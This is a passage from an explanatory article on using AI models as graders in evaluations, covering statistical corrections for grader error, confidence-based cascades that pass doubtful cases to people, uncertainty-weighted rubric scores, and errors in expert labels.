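| 50 | ±14.3 | ±13.6 | ±9.8 |
| 200 | ±8.0 | ±6.8 | ±5.2 |
| 800 | ±5.5 | ±3.4 | ±2.9 |

The usual calculation would give the raw pass rate of 62% a margin of only ±3.0, because it leaves out the grader's mistakes. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, confidence intervals calculated this way almost never contained the true rate.

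The standard correction does worse here than using the experts' labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculated that, for a very large test and a grader equally accurate on true passes and true failures, the correction does better than the labels alone only when the grader is right more than about 85% of the time. Even at 90%, it does better only if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of seven graders met the condition on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. GPT-4.1 mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, where the task was easier.

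When Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to estimate how often each of six chatbots won on Chatbot Arena, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

Comparing two models takes even more labels because both estimates are uncertain. With 200 labels for each model and the lower specificity on B's answers, the estimated gap between A and B would be 10 ± 14 points with the standard correction and 10 ± 8 with PPI++, so only the PPI++ estimate would show that A is better.

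PPI++ did better in Fiedler's experiment too. In mathematics it put the two models within a point of each other. In biology it was the only method to find that Gemma 3 was ahead, but it put the lead at 13 to 15 points when the true figure was 4.8. PPI++ needs labelled answers that are typical of the test. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the model passes more often in the labelled sample than in the test, as can happen with old labels. The standard correction still works despite such a difference, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. PPI++ is therefore the better choice when experts can label a random sample of each model's current answers.

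AICET's researchers corrected for their graders' leniency with a regression, fitted to five sets of model output that people spent about 200 hours labelling. The largest error in their estimates was 17.6% without correction, 14.8% with a majority vote of 14 graders and 1.2% with the regression. A simpler rule, which rejected an output if at least 4 of the 14 graders rejected it, reduced the largest error to 2.8%. This rule worked because the graders rarely rejected anything, so a few rejections were strong evidence of a fault.

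### When failures are rare

The opposite rule can be right when a grader watches a live product for rare failures. Suppose one message in 10,000 is unsafe, and the grader catches every unsafe message but also flags 1% of the safe ones. In 100,000 messages, it raises 10 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The correction doesn't help much here, because an evaluator who puts the false alarm rate at 0.9% when it is really 1% will estimate the share of unsafe messages at about 11 times its true value. Analysts who want to fix the failures also have to find them among the false alarms.

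In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Russell (2026) reports that only 0.6% of the flags raised by MagicSchool's graders pointed to real failures. MagicSchool's AI tools serve millions of teachers and students. The company began flagging an answer only if it failed every one of several gradings, chose the best model for each of its 21 graders separately, and made the rubrics less strict. The share of flags that pointed to real failures rose to 49%, and false flags fell by 99%.

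The graders still caught every serious failure in a test set the company had created. That is reassuring about blatant failures but not about subtle ones, which now pass if just one of the repeated gradings is lenient.

### Accepting confident verdicts and passing on the rest

A statistical correction corrects the overall pass rate but doesn't change individual verdicts. An evaluator who needs reliable verdicts on individual answers can accept only those the grader is confident about and send the rest to a stronger grader or a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) provides a method for setting the confidence threshold.

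Jung and colleagues use graders that choose the better of two answers. They first asked the model to state its confidence, then tried using the probability it assigned to its choice, but both figures were far too high, even with GPT-4. They therefore had the model imitate human annotators. The grader judges each new pair five times, each time after seeing five choices by a different annotator. Its confidence is the average probability it gives to the winning answer, so it is low when the imitated annotators disagree.

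The evaluator then sets the threshold on pairs that people have labelled:

1. Choose a target, such as 90% agreement with the human majority, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%.
2. Start with a very high threshold and count how many of the verdicts above it contradict the human majority.
3. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the count becomes too high to rule out a true disagreement rate above 10%.

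For example, suppose 100 labelled verdicts are above the threshold and 5 of them contradict the human majority. If the true disagreement rate were 10%, 5 or fewer contradictions would occur 6% of the time, which is within the accepted risk, so the evaluator can lower the threshold. Six or fewer would occur 12% of the time, so with 6 contradictions the evaluator has to stop, even though the observed disagreement rate is only 6%.

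The guarantee is that, with at least 90% probability, the accepted verdicts will agree with the human majority at least 90% of the time. It holds for any grader, but only if the new pairs come from the same source as the labelled ones. Because it covers the accepted verdicts as a group, some kinds of answer may still have a much higher error rate.

Jung and colleagues tested a cascade in which Mistral 7B judged first, GPT-3.5 judged the pairs on which Mistral had low confidence, and GPT-4 judged any that remained. They used 500 labelled pairs of summaries to set the thresholds and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data.

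| Method | Pairs with an accepted verdict | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, every verdict accepted | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence of at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold set without a safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the full procedure | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The cascade met its target, and the two cheaper models supplied more than half of the accepted verdicts, but 44% of the pairs were left without a verdict. With a target of 80% on conversations with chatbots, the cascade accepted verdicts on 79.1% of the pairs, and the cheaper models supplied 88.1% of those verdicts.

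All three models are now very old, and stronger graders would probably leave fewer pairs for people to judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* applied a similar idea to rubrics in 2026 and also saved much of the cost.

A pass rate calculated from the accepted verdicts alone is misleading because it leaves out the hard cases. For example, an evaluator might accept the grader's verdicts on 56% of the answers, with 80% of those answers passing. If people grade the rest and pass only half of them, the overall pass rate is 0.56 × 80% + 0.44 × 50% = 67%. If people can't grade all the remaining answers, they can grade a random sample of them.

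### Counting doubtful verdicts for less

An evaluator using a rubric can also keep doubtful verdicts but give them less weight. Pan, Yang and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (October 2026). The grader judges each criterion six times, each time with a different wording of the same instructions. The majority decides the verdict, and the more the six judgments disagree, the less weight the verdict gets.

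Pan and colleagues set the weights using about 2,000 verdicts with known correct labels. For each verdict, they measured how far the average of the six votes was from the correct label, counting "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0. If five of six votes on a new criterion are "met", the average is 1/6 away from the majority verdict. The weight is then roughly the share of labelled verdicts whose average was at least 1/6 away from the correct label. If 400 of the 2,000 were that far away, the weight is 0.2. A unanimous verdict always gets a weight of 1.

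In their example, an anxious user asks how to handle a job interview, and people prefer a warm answer to a curt one. The grader mistakenly credits the curt answer with an empathetic tone, so the curt answer meets four of five criteria and the warm one three. With a weight of 0.2 for tone and 1 for each of the other criteria, the scores become 3.2/4.2 and 3/4.2, or 76% and 71%. The curt answer still wins, but by 5 points instead of 20. The result would reverse only if the six votes overturned the verdict on tone or the weights of other criteria changed as well.

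Pan and colleagues report that their method consistently chose the preferred answer more often than equal weights did on five sets of answer pairs, and that it also gave better results when used as a reward in training. The size of the gain seems to depend on the test. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the grader, four rival ways of discounting uncertain verdicts raised accuracy by about 1 point or less on RubricBench (from 78.0%), but by 6 to 11 points on a difficult part of RewardBench 2 (from 62.5%).

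The method mathematically guarantees that correct verdicts rarely get a low weight. For instance, at most 10% of all verdicts will be both correct and weighted at 0.1 or less. The method does not guarantee that wrong verdicts get a low weight. If the grader misunderstands a criterion in the same way under all six wordings, its wrong verdict gets full weight.

Weighting by certainty also ignores each criterion's importance. In the stroke rubric, an uncertain verdict on whether the answer directs the patient to emergency care would count less than a certain verdict on whether it mentions the time. A developer could multiply the certainty weight by the criterion's points, but an answer's score would still depend partly on how easy it was to grade.

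### When the human labels are wrong

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that the experts agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. On HealthBench, where physicians often disagreed, a grader's sensitivity and specificity depend on which physician supplies the labels.

Experts who agree can still be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026), a test of calculations in theoretical physics, several correct answers were first marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

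A correction can't detect errors in the labels and will even introduce them into an accurate score. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a perfect grader reports a pass rate of 80%. If the official solutions are wrong for 40 of those 800 questions, labels based on them show 760 passes and 240 failures. Measured against these labels, the grader catches only 200 of the 240 failures, so its specificity appears to be 0.83. The correction then lowers the pass rate from 80% to 76%.

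The problem gets worse as models improve. If a model gets 980 of 1,000 questions right and the official solutions are wrong for 20 of those, the labels show 40 failures, half of which are the experts' mistakes.

Experts can find many of these errors by rechecking every case where the grader and the label disagree. They should also recheck a random sample of the cases where the two agree. Otherwise they will miss the cases where both are wrong, and the grader will look more accurate than it is.
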